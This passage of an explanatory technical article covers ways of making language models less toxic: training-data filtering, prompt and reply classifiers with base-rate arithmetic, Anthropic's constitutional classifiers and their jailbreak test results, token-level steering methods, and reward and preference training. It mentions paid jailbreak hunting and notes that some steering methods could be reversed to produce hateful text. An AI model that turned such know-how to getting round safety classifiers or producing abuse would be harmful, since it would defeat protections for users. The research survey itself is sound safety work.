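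These results come from one small model and one forum. Li and colleagues chose the 10% version because it had scored best on these tests, and they say other developers would have to find their own best proportion by experiment. Keeping toxic data makes sense only if someone corrects the model afterwards and users cannot undo the correction. Anyone who downloaded the uncorrected version would have a model more toxic than one trained on filtered text.

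### Checking prompts and replies

After training, developers can add an input classifier, which scores the user's prompt before the model responds, and an output classifier, which scores the reply. Scoring the prompt and reply separately can miss harm that is only apparent when they are read together. The reply "Yes, nearly all of them" is harmless by itself but hateful if the user asked whether immigrants are criminals. An exchange classifier avoids this problem by scoring the reply together with the prompt.

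*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open-weight classifier that returns the kind of harm and a confidence score along with a yes-or-no verdict. With this extra information, an application could automatically block a request for help with a cyberattack if the confidence is high, but send a doubtful request for regulated advice to a larger classifier or a human reviewer.

Even a good classifier raises many false alarms when harmful text is rare. Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000,000 replies, of which 0.5% are toxic, and a filter catches 95% of the toxic replies but wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

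| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 4,750 | 250 | 5,000 |
| Not toxic | 19,900 | 975,100 | 995,000 |
| Total | 24,650 | 975,350 | 1,000,000 |

Only 4,750 of the 24,650 flagged replies, or 19%, are toxic. The filter wrongly flags just 2% of the harmless replies, but harmless replies outnumber toxic ones 199 to 1. On a test set that is half toxic, 98% of the texts it flagged would be toxic. Its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.05% for even 90% of the chatbot replies it flags to be toxic.

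The table also shows that about one in 3,900 replies that pass the filter is toxic, compared with one in 200 before filtering.

### Regeneration and best-of-n selection

A program that rejects a reply can have the model generate new ones until one passes. In the example, this adds little computation, because getting a passing reply takes an average of only 1.03 attempts. Regeneration has the same effect on the output as banning a word and rescaling the rest, because every text that passes keeps its probability relative to the others. The KL divergence from the original model is ln(1/0.975), or about 0.025.

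Regeneration works much less well on prompts that strongly invite abuse. Suppose a prompt leads to a toxic reply nine times in ten, and the filter keeps the same error rates. Each attempt then has a 4.5% chance of producing a toxic reply that the filter misses and a 9.8% chance of producing a harmless one that it lets through, so 14.3% of attempts pass. The program needs seven attempts on average, and 31% of the replies that reach users are toxic.

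Best-of-n selection generates $n$ replies, scores them all and returns the best-scoring one. If each reply has a 3% chance of being toxic, and the replies are independent, the chance that three replies are all toxic is 0.03³, or about one in 37,000. With a perfect scorer, choosing from three replies would therefore almost always return a non-toxic one.

A real scorer makes mistakes, and choosing the best score tends to select them. If a classifier gives low toxicity scores to polite contempt for a minority, a reply of that kind can beat a blunt but harmless one. The selection also operates when nothing is wrong, so it can favour bland text over useful text. It can change the output more than regeneration does, with a KL divergence from the original model of up to

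$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

or about 0.64 for four replies.

Best-of-$n$ selection also multiplies the computation needed to generate a reply by $n$, and users can't see any text until the finished replies have been compared. A classifier that checks the text in small batches can let users read the reply as it is generated, and can stop it partway through.

### False alarms and costs in deployed systems

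Some of the most detailed figures on deployed filters come from Anthropic, which makes Claude. Its "constitutional classifiers" are meant to stop people from getting information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers write rules on what is allowed, have a language model generate example conversations from them, and train the classifiers on those conversations.

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the original classifiers increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic had earlier reported that the increase in refusals was not statistically significant.

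Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four designs in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They paid people to look for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and counted those that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The costs in the table are relative to the older design, which used separate classifiers.

| Design | Computing cost | Share of real queries refused | Serious attacks found |
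|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

Most of the compute savings come from checking conversations in two stages. The first check uses little compute and screens every conversation, then passes the suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because it only refers conversations and does not refuse them.

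In the base-rate example, a second check can remove most of the false positives. Suppose the 24,650 flagged replies go to another classifier with the same error rates, whose mistakes are independent of the first one's. It would flag about 4,510 of the toxic replies and only 398 of the harmless ones, so 92% of the replies flagged twice would be toxic. However, the two checks together would miss about 490 toxic replies, while the first alone missed 250.

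Two classifiers tend to make some of the same mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this overlap by using a probe, a simple formula that computes a score from the activations of the model generating the text. The probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. A probe also adds very little computation, because the model has already computed the activations. For one open model, they estimate that a probe needs 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Because the probe doesn't change the activations, it is a filter and not a form of steering.

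The group ran the final design on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic on to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to the computation required. The 0.05% includes any queries that were correctly flagged, so the rate of false alarms could be lower. The attack figures are less certain because only one to five serious attacks were found against each of the three newer designs, so their ranking could be due to chance.

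A toxicity filter would probably not match these figures. Requests for help with weapons concern a few technical subjects, while insults can come up in any conversation and people disagree about which remarks are insulting.

Even for weapons, a low false-alarm rate depends on how much the developer chooses to block. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, its safeguards were deliberately strict and took effect in less than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes on harmless requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company chose to block almost all biology queries at first because waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Flagged requests went to a less capable model, so users with harmless questions still got an answer, though perhaps a worse one. In August 2026, after the company had written more detailed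 rules and retrained the classifier, the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%.

### Why false claims get through

A filter can recognise most insults from their wording and tone, but whether a claim is false depends on facts outside the text. The sentences "The trial enrolled 3,000 people" and "The trial enrolled 30,000 people" are both grammatical and neutral in tone, and at most one is true of any given trial. A classifier given only the sentence must have learned the fact in training to judge it correctly, and the fact may have changed since then.

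A classifier trained on known misinformation can learn which subjects and phrases often go with it. But a correction usually has to mention the claim it corrects. "Cracking your knuckles does not cause arthritis" shares almost all its words with the myth, so a filter that responds to those words will block the correction too. A chatbot also tends to state myths in the same even tone as facts, which leaves the filter without clues such as capital letters and angry language.

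Weaker detection makes the base-rate problem worse. Suppose that 5% of a chatbot's factual claims are false, and that a filter catches 60% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. Out of 1,000,000 claims, it would flag 30,000 false ones and 95,000 true ones, and let 20,000 false ones through. Regeneration would not help much, because a model that has learned a myth is likely to repeat it. Best-of-n selection would also help little if every candidate contains the myth or the scorer cannot recognise it.

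Filtering the training data for falsehood is difficult for similar reasons. Developers can leave out websites with a poor record for accuracy, but this would discard many true statements and miss the errors on reliable sites. Removing every page that mentions a myth would also remove the pages that debunk it. It might also make the model worse at recognising the myth, as toxicity filtering did with toxic language, though Li and colleagues leave open whether their results extend beyond toxicity.

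Blocking a whole subject, as Anthropic did with biology, is a poor substitute for checking individual claims. A chatbot that refused every question about vaccines would spread no vaccine myths, but it would also withhold correct information. To block only the myths, a filter has to compare each claim with outside evidence, such as search results or a trusted reference work.

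## Steering the choice of each word

A program can make insults less likely by changing the probability of each candidate token before it picks one, rather than by filtering the finished text.

### Bayes' rule as a steering rule

Let $a$ be the attribute that a developer wants, such as being non-toxic. The language model supplies $P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, the probability of token $x_t$ after the text so far. Steering requires $P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, a)$, the probability of that token among only those texts that turn out to have the attribute. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new information, connects them:

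$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, a) \;\propto\; P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \cdot P(a \mid x_{\le t})$$

The sign ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. The last term, the attribute probability, is the chance that the finished text will have the attribute if it continues with this token. Many methods raise it to a power $\omega$, which sets the strength of control:

$$P_\omega(x_t) \;\propto\; P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \cdot P(a \mid x_{\le t})^{\omega}$$

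A strength of 0 leaves the model unchanged, and a strength of 1 applies Bayes' rule. Suppose the text so far is "The man who cut me off in traffic is", and only three words can follow.

| Next word | Model's probability | Chance of staying non-toxic | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| a | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.005 |
| in | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

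At strength 1, the products are 0.475, 0.03 and 0.18. Dividing each by their sum, 0.685, gives the new probabilities. The word "a" is harmless in itself, and no word list would contain it, but it loses probability because an insult usually follows it here.

The sum of 0.685 is also the chance that the unsteered model writes a non-toxic text. Regeneration with a perfect filter would discard the other 31.5% of attempts, and the remaining texts would begin with the three words in the same proportions, 0.69, 0.04 and 0.26. Steering produces these proportions without the discarded attempts. This saves little work when two texts in three are acceptable, but a great deal when only one in 10,000 is.

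If the attribute probabilities were exact, steering every token at strength 1 would produce only non-toxic texts and leave their relative likelihoods unchanged. Higher strengths distort those likelihoods. Yang and Klein (2021) avoid them in *FUDGE* for that reason, but most other groups accept the distortion in return for firmer control.

### Early ways to estimate the attribute probability

The model's own probabilities are available at every step, so the hard part is estimating the attribute probability. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers published five well-known methods for doing this, all for models that only continued text. These methods are now mainly of historical interest, though researchers still borrow from them and compare newer methods against them.

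Control codes avoid the estimate. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters on 140 GB of text, with a code in front of each passage to mark its source or type. The model therefore learned $P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, a)$ directly. From the opening "A knife", it produced a scene with a scream and a weeping spider when given the code for horror stories, and "A knife is a tool and this one does the job well" when given the code for product reviews. A further code could set the star rating of a review. But the developers had to choose the codes before training, which took about two weeks, and adding an attribute could mean training again.

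Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, left an existing GPT-2 model untouched and attached a tiny classifier to it. Their method, PPLM, can use a list of words on a topic or a single layer with about a thousand trained numbers. The program computes the classifier's gradient, which shows how to change the model's activations so that the classifier's score rises fastest. Each token takes four steps:

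1. The program runs the model and scores the text with the classifier.
2. It works backwards from the score to find the gradient.
3. It shifts the activations stored for earlier tokens in that direction, and repeats these steps 3 to 10 times.
4. It recomputes the probabilities of the next token and draws one.

PPLM is also an early form of activation steering, because it alters activations. Unrestrained shifts soon produce unnatural text that merely fools the classifier. Dathathri and colleagues therefore penalized the KL divergence between the steered and original probabilities, then blended the two distributions before drawing a token. The repeated passes through the network made the method very slow. On the largest GPT-2, PPLM took 3.1 seconds per token, compared with 0.06 seconds without steering.

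That measurement comes from Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, who needed only 0.095 seconds per token. They fine-tuned a small language model with two control codes, one for the wanted attribute and one for its opposite, $\bar a$. Bayes' rule then turns this model into a classifier:

$$P(a \mid x_{\le t}) = \frac{P(a)\,P(x_{\le t} \mid a)}{P(a)\,P(x_{\le t} \mid a) + P(\bar a)\,P(x_{\le t} \mid \bar a)}$$

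A candidate token gains probability if the text so far plus that token is more probable under the wanted code than under its opposite. One run of a language model gives probabilities for the whole vocabulary, so two runs, one per code, are enough to score every candidate. An ordinary classifier would need a separate run for each of tens of thousands of tokens.

The comparison also cancels whatever the two codes have in common. After training on film reviews, the small model often writes words such as "cinematic" under either code, so the comparison barely raises their probability. When Krause and colleagues used the small model to guide GPT-2 in continuing the openings of book chapters, the text read like a book and had the intended positive or negative tone. The small model's own continuations did not read like a book.

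Yang and Klein trained a classifier on unfinished text. Their method, FUDGE, cuts off every training text after each token and gives each fragment the label of the complete text. If a rant about traffic ends in an insult, the fragment "The man who cut me off in traffic is a" gets the label "toxic", although it contains no insult yet. The classifier learns to predict the label of a complete text from its beginning. To save time, FUDGE scores only the 200 most probable next tokens according to the language model.

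They tested this method of looking ahead on poetry. GPT-2 received the first line of the closing couplet of each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and had to add a second line that had ten syllables with the right stresses, rhymed with the first and ended a sentence. Three classifiers scored metre, rhyme and sentence ending, and the program added the logarithms of their scores. FUDGE met all the conditions in 44% of cases, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned GPT-2 and none for PPLM or plain GPT-2. In one line that had to rhyme with "fear", the program chose "pretty" before "clear", which put "clear" on the tenth syllable. Shakespeare's own lines passed only 45% of the time, so the automatic checks were a narrow measure of verse.

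### Experts and anti-experts

The fifth method, DExperts, works directly on logits. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on non-toxic online comments, as the expert, and another on toxic comments, as the anti-expert. At each token, the program combines their logits, $z^+$ and $z^-$, with the logits $z$ of the model it is steering:

$$\tilde P(x_t) = \text{softmax}\big(z + \alpha\,(z^+ - z^-)\big) \;\propto\; P(x_t)\left(\frac{P^+(x_t)}{P^-(x_t)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

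Here $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A token gains probability if the expert assigns it a higher probability than the anti-expert does. After the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", the anti-expert assigns a higher probability to "her" than to "his". Neither word is offensive, but "her" is more likely to start a violent scene.

The formula is close to Bayes' rule. For a perfect expert and anti-expert, the ratio $P^+/P^-$ is proportional to the odds of a non-toxic text, meaning the chance that it stays non-toxic divided by the chance that it does not. Odds spread out more than probabilities, so DExperts steers harder at the same nominal strength. In the traffic example, perfect experts would give these values:

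| Next word | Original model | Expert | Anti-expert | Steered, α = 1 | Steered, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| a | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.003 | 0.00002 |
| in | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

The perfect expert's probabilities equal those from Bayes' rule at strength 1. DExperts goes further by also lowering the probability of "in", which is nearly as safe as "probably". Real experts are much less certain, and Liu and colleagues chose α = 2 after comparing several values. Before steering, they also discard tokens that have very low probability under the original model, so a disagreement between the experts cannot restore an odd word.

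The method needs little data. The full training set had about 160,000 toxic comments, but fine-tuning on about 650 of them for three minutes was enough to match GeDi's toxicity scores. The method also worked on a version of GPT-3 that the group could access only through OpenAI's interface, which at the time gave the probabilities of the 100 most likely tokens.

Reversing the sign of α steers the text in the opposite direction. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use the method to generate hateful text. In a small rewriting demonstration, they steered sentences towards a negative tone, and "Oatmilk is tasty and good for the environment" became a claim that oat milk is toxic and bad for the environment. The program controlled only the tone, but the factual claim changed too.

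### DExperts tested again

Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, repeated the DExperts experiment with the smallest GPT-2 and the original experts. They lowered α to 1.5 because the text sounded unnatural at 2.

| Test | Model | Outputs scored as toxic | Time per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | GPT-2 | 4.2% | 0.2 s |
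| RealToxicityPrompts | GPT-2 with DExperts | 0% | 2.0 s |
| ToxiGen | GPT-2 with DExperts | 1.5% | 3.2 s |

The group concludes that DExperts handles open abuse perfectly but is weaker against implicit hate, which ToxiGen's prompts are meant to provoke. The fall from 4.2% to zero supports the original finding, though the test was mild because it used a subset of the prompts and scored one continuation for each instead of the worst of 25. The evidence on implicit hate is more limited. Nobody ran plain GPT-2 on the ToxiGen prompts, so the 1.5% could be a large improvement or none at all. Perspective, which scored the outputs, also tends to miss this kind of hate.

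Surana and colleagues attribute the longer time on ToxiGen to harder prompts. But DExperts does the same computation for each token whatever the prompt, and the ToxiGen outputs could be up to 30 tokens long instead of 20, which alone would raise the time from 2.0 seconds to about 3.0. The tenfold slowdown on the first test looks partly avoidable, since running three models of equal size should take about three times as long as running one.

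Results on harder prompts are more mixed. *From Chaos to Cure* (Shang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested DExperts on three open models with about 7 billion parameters. On randomly chosen prompts, DExperts cut the share that led to toxic text by more than half, for example from 59% to 26% for Llama 2. On the most toxic prompts, the share for Llama 2 fell by less than half, from 96% to 54%.

DExperts did worse still in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026). On 1,199 difficult prompts at a temperature of 0.1, it reduced the share with toxic output only from 64% to 56%. A likely reason is that such a low temperature gives one token nearly all the probability. If the program then discards improbable tokens before steering, it has hardly any alternatives left to promote.

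### A property of the whole text

All these methods face the same obstacle. Toxicity is a property of the complete text, but the program has to commit to one token at a time. The exact attribute probability is an average over every possible continuation $x_{>t}$:

$$P(a \mid x_{\le t}) = \sum_{x_{>t}} P(a \mid x_{\le t}, x_{>t}) \; P(x_{>t} \mid x_{\le t})$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 tokens left to write, there are about $10^{94}$ possible continuations, and the program would have to sum over all of them for each candidate token.

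A program can estimate the sum by sampling a few continuations, but this is unreliable for rare attributes. If one continuation in 1,000 is toxic, 100 samples will contain no toxic text about nine times out of ten. Trained guides such as FUDGE and GeDi replace the sum with a learned estimate. *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) argues that such a guide must implicitly learn both how texts tend to continue and how to judge them, which is hard to train reliably. Training the guide on online comments also creates a mismatch, because the guide then predicts how a comment would continue, while the sum covers continuations from the model being steered.

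Mistakes also accumulate, because a mildly rude word affects every later prediction. Shang and colleagues replaced the toxic parts of prompts with milder wording and found that GPT-2's continuations became less toxic. They then trained a small add-on model on pairs of toxic and milder text. The add-on first works out a cleaner version of the prompt, then corrects the main model's response to fit that version. During part of its training it only copies text, which teaches it to leave good responses unchanged.

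### Looking ahead with a simpler model

Weng and colleagues' method, TRACE, computes the sum exactly, but for a hidden Markov model, which is simpler than the language model that generates the text. At every position, a hidden Markov model is in one of a fixed number of hidden states. The probabilities of the token it produces and of the next state depend only on the current state.

To prepare, the group trains the hidden Markov model once on a large number of texts from the language model. Then, for each attribute, it fits a weight between 0 and 1 to every token in the vocabulary, so that multiplying the weights of all the tokens in a text gives roughly the probability that the text has the attribute. For an attribute such as non-toxicity, an insult gets a low weight and most words get a weight near 1.

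A toy version with two states shows why the sum becomes easy. Suppose tokens from the "calm" state have a weight of 1, and tokens from the "angry" state have an average weight of 0.5. After a calm token, the next is calm with probability 0.9 and angry with probability 0.1. After an angry token, the next is angry with probability 0.8 and calm with probability 0.2. The expected product of the weights still to come is then:

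| Tokens left | From calm | From angry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.9 × 1 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.885 | 0.2 × 1 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.43 |

Each row depends only on the row above it, so an extra token multiplies the number of possible continuations but adds only one row of work. The program fills in this table backwards from the end of the text and stores it before writing begins. During generation, it tracks how likely each state is given the text so far. For every candidate token, it updates those likelihoods, looks up the stored values and gets an attribute probability to use in Bayes' rule.

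TRACE takes about 1.1 times as long per token as ordinary generation, while Weng and colleagues report that GeDi and DExperts take two to three times as long. Adding an attribute to TRACE requires only fitting new weights, which takes about ten seconds. When the group imitated the styles of 76 characters, fitting took three seconds per character. TRACE combines attributes by multiplying their weights, and this produced text that was both political and non-toxic.

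The weights are crude, since "idiot" has the same weight in "he is an idiot" and "he is not an idiot". The group confirms that neural classifiers assess toxicity better, but argues that exact look-ahead makes up for this weakness. Its comparison with older methods is unreliable. It lists plain GPT-2 as producing toxic text for 25% of prompts and PPLM for 52%, which suggests that PPLM doubled the toxicity. But the PPLM figure matches the one in the 2021 DExperts paper, where plain GPT-2 also scored 52%, so the scorer had probably changed since then. TRACE's reduction from 25% to under 3% on GPT-2 is better evidence.

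A hidden Markov model also loses most of the information in the text it has processed. In *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2026) show that its predictions barely change when "employee" replaces "coach" in "they fired the coach after just one", although "season" should be a much more likely next word with "coach". They also prove that a model with n states can carry at most log₂(n) bits of information from the past to the future, which is 10 bits for 1,024 states.

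Their method, LTLA (Learning to Look Ahead), uses one extra layer to estimate the probability of each hidden state from the language model's activations on the text so far. The hidden Markov model then looks ahead from these estimates. Its own probabilities never change, so the stored table remains valid for every prompt. LTLA also avoids running the language model once for each candidate token, because a single update of the states covers the whole vocabulary and takes little compute. Generation takes 14% longer than without steering.

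The extra context made the look-ahead model much better at predicting the next token, with 60% lower perplexity. But it hardly affected toxicity: 1.5% of prompts led to toxic output, compared with 1.6% for the version with an ordinary hidden Markov model. Yidou-Weng and colleagues describe a fall in "average toxicity" from 0.254 to 0.015, but the TRACE paper gives the same 0.254 as the share of prompts with at least one toxic output. When sentences had to contain certain keywords, LTLA met every requirement and FUDGE met 47%. A program can check exactly whether a keyword is present, but LTLA still relies on the crude weights for toxicity.

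### Steering without an extra model

Two recent methods need neither experts nor a look-ahead model. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DSCD*, take their anti-expert from inside the model itself. A program can apply the model's final step, which produces the next-token probabilities, to the activations of any earlier layer. The method picks out three of these layers:

- The toxic layer is where the activations for a safe and an unsafe response differ most.
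- The safety layer is the one whose predictions differ most from those of the toxic layer.
- The hallucination layer is the one whose predictions differ most from those of the last layer.

The program adds the probabilities from the toxic and hallucination layers and subtracts those from the safety layer. It then divides the last layer's probabilities by the result and rescales them. Here is the traffic example with invented values for the inner layers:

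| Next word | Last layer | Toxic | Hallucination | Safety | Combined | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.625 |
| a | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.125 |
| in | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

Division alone could promote absurd words that have a low probability in every layer, so the program first excludes tokens far less likely than the last layer's most probable token. A faster version uses one fixed toxic layer for each model instead of searching for it with every prompt.

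Dong and colleagues tested the method on prompts designed to draw unsafe answers from chat models. The share of safe answers rose from 37% to 57% for Qwen2 and from 52% to 59% for Llama 2. These gains are modest compared with those from a method that edits the weights, which reached 99% on the same Llama 2 model. The procedure also doesn't show that the safety and hallucination layers have the roles they are named for, because the program selects them only for being different from another layer.

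Saglam and Kalogerias leave the model's probabilities alone and adjust its input. The numbers that represent the prompt's tokens are called embeddings, and changing them slightly leads to a different continuation. Their method, TIDE, looks for a small change that makes the continuation less toxic:

1. The program generates a continuation and scores it, and stops if the score is below 0.5.
2. It adds random noise to the embeddings several times, 16 times for one Llama model, and generates and scores a continuation for each version.
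3. It averages the noise, giving most weight to the versions that changed the score most, and so estimates which direction raises toxicity.
4. It moves the embeddings a short way in the opposite direction and starts again.

Written as a formula, with $X$ for the embeddings, $\Phi$ for the toxicity score of the continuation, $U_i$ for the noise and $\mu$ for its size, the estimated direction is

$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\Phi(X + \mu U_i) - \Phi(X)}{\mu}\, U_i$$

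The program writes the whole continuation and scores the result, so it never has to predict how a text will turn out. A limit on the total change keeps the embeddings close to the originals, and in every trial the altered embeddings still mapped back to the same words.

On the 1,199 difficult prompts where DExperts had little effect, TIDE reduced the share with toxic output from 64% to 0.3%. That figure overstates the method's effect, because TIDE keeps going until the text scores below 0.5 on Perspective, the same classifier that grades the result. Toxicity also fell when a different classifier graded the text. But Saglam and Kalogerias compare TIDE with six other steering methods and not with plain regeneration, which could also make dozens of attempts per prompt.

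The search usually ends after about three rounds, but it can take up to nine seconds, compared with about one second for a rival method that uses a trained reward model. It also requires direct access to the embeddings, which users don't have if they can only type text into a chatbot. Anyone with that access could reverse the method to search for the most toxic continuation.

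## Changing the model itself: training and activation steering

Steering a model word by word requires a guide that runs throughout generation. Developers can instead change the model's weights to make insults less likely, or shift its activations along a direction they found in advance.

### From clean text to a reward

The simplest approach, domain-adaptive training, continues pretraining on text with the desired attribute. Gehman and colleagues more than halved GPT-2's toxicity probability this way. But the model sees only clean text, with no toxic examples marked as wrong. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) write in *Quark* that the model may also overfit to the new text and lose some of its general abilities.

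A toxicity classifier can mark text as wrong, but it scores a whole text and doesn't show which words to change. Reinforcement learning can work with such a score. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the usual objective is

$$\max_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{KL}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_0\big)$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the model in training and $p_0$ is a frozen copy of the original. The first term is the average reward $r$ of the model's texts, for example their non-toxicity scores. The second is a penalty for drifting from the original model, and $\beta$ sets its size. Without the penalty, a model could get full reward by answering every prompt with the same harmless sentence.

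The best possible model under this objective has a simple form:

$$p^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p_0(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the reward is the logarithm of the attribute probability, this is the steering formula based on Bayes' rule with a strength of $1/\beta$, applied to whole texts. Training moves the guide's work into the weights. In the example of the neighbour who thinks that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, suppose that "stupid" earns a reward of 0 and the other two words earn 1:

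| Next word | Original model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| wrong | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| stupid | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

A smaller penalty makes the insult rarer. It also makes "right" more likely, because this reward measures politeness and ignores truth.

### Quark

The standard algorithm for this objective is proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. It generates texts, scores them, and changes the weights in small steps to favour texts that score better than expected. Estimating the expected score usually takes an additional model, which can double the number of weights to train.

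Lu and colleagues designed Quark to avoid this extra machinery. It repeats three steps:

1. The model continues a set of prompts, and a classifier scores each continuation.
2. The program sorts all the continuations collected so far by score and divides them into five equal groups, each with its own label.
3. The model learns to predict each continuation from its prompt and its group's label, with a KL penalty for drifting from the original.

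From the second round of training on, Quark adds the label of the highest-scoring group to every prompt, and it continues to do so after training. The labels work like CTRL's control codes, except that the model learns them from its own scored output. Quark also reverses the order of the distributions in the KL penalty, which discourages the model from dropping words that the original model would use.

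The group tested the large version of GPT-2 on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, generating 25 continuations for each. They used a larger GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of the output.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.527 | 0.520 | 11.3 |
| Domain-adaptive training | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.2 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.4 |
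| PPO | 0.218 | 0.044 | 14.3 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 0.035 | 12.5 |

Quark, which trains the model with a reward, reduced toxicity the most and barely raised perplexity. The output became slightly less varied, with the measure of distinct word pairs falling from 0.85 to 0.80. The improvement carried over to short-story prompts, where the toxicity probability fell from 0.610 to 0.018.

The test favoured the reward-based methods because Perspective both supplied the reward and graded the result. Changes in Perspective may also account for part of the gap, since Lu and colleagues scored PPO and Quark in 2022 but took the figures for domain-adaptive training and DExperts from the 2021 DExperts paper. Human judges saw smaller differences. They found Quark's text less toxic than plain GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%. Against both PPO and domain-adaptive training, they found Quark's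 text less toxic in 12% of comparisons and more toxic in 12%, although the paper describes Quark as less toxic than every rival.

A developer can reward any property that a program can score. When the group rewarded negative sentiment instead, the share of positive continuations after positive prompts fell from 99% to 28%.

### Preference training

Developers of chat assistants replaced the toxicity score with human preferences. InstructGPT used PPO with a reward model that had learned to predict people's rankings. A later method, direct preference optimisation or DPO, does without the reward model. It rearranges the formula for the best model to express the reward through the model's own probabilities:

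$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt}$$

The constant cancels when DPO compares two responses to the same prompt. Training can therefore work directly on pairs of a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, with the loss

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

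where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the original model. The model doesn't need to generate any text during training. SimPO, a newer variant, also drops the original model and uses the average log probability of each response as its reward.

### Contrastive perplexity

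A pair of responses can differ in many ways besides toxicity. Klein and Nabi (2025), in *Contrastive Perplexity for Controlled Generation*, use sentences that differ as little as possible. For each harmless sentence, an uncensored model writes several polite paraphrases and several toxic ones. "The essay is total garbage", for example, has the polite counterpart "The essay should be improved." The training then separates the two sets by their perplexity $\phi$:

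$$J = \frac{\sum_{x \in \mathcal{P}} e^{-|\phi(x)-c|}}{\sum_{x \in \mathcal{P}} e^{-|\phi(x)-c|} + \alpha \sum_{x \in \mathcal{N}} e^{-|\phi(x)-c|}}$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the polite set, $\mathcal{N}$ the toxic set, $c$ the average perplexity of the polite set, and $\alpha$ the weight of the toxic set. The loss is $-\ln J$. Suppose two polite versions have perplexities of 10 and 12, so $c$ is 11, and one toxic version has a perplexity of 11.5. With $\alpha = 1$, $J$ is about 0.55 and the loss is 0.60. If training raises the toxic version's perplexity to 20, the loss falls almost to zero.

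The formula would equally reward a perplexity on toxic text far below the average, but in practice that perplexity rose. For Mistral-7B, an open model, it rose from 5.04 to 7.94 on a set of toxic sentences, while perplexity on ordinary encyclopedia text rose only from 7.20 to 7.27.

Klein and Nabi compared the method with other kinds of training on the same model. The prompts were toxic and racist statements, and a hate-speech classifier judged the continuations. Similarity measures how close the continuation is in meaning to the prompt.

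| Training | Toxic outputs | Similarity | Relative training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1% | 0.48 | – |
| SimPO | 28.3% | 0.46 | 3.5 |
| PPO | 13.9% | 0.35 | 4 |
| DPO | 7.4% | 0.32 | 2.3 |
| Contrastive perplexity | 4.3% | 0.40 | 1 |

The lead over DPO is uncertain because DPO's results varied by about three points between training runs, as much as the lead itself. Results also differed by model. The toxic share fell from 59% to 37% for Falcon-7B and from 77% to 11% for Llama 2. But Llama 2's similarity dropped from 0.84 to 0.24, where Klein and Nabi consider output to have started degenerating.

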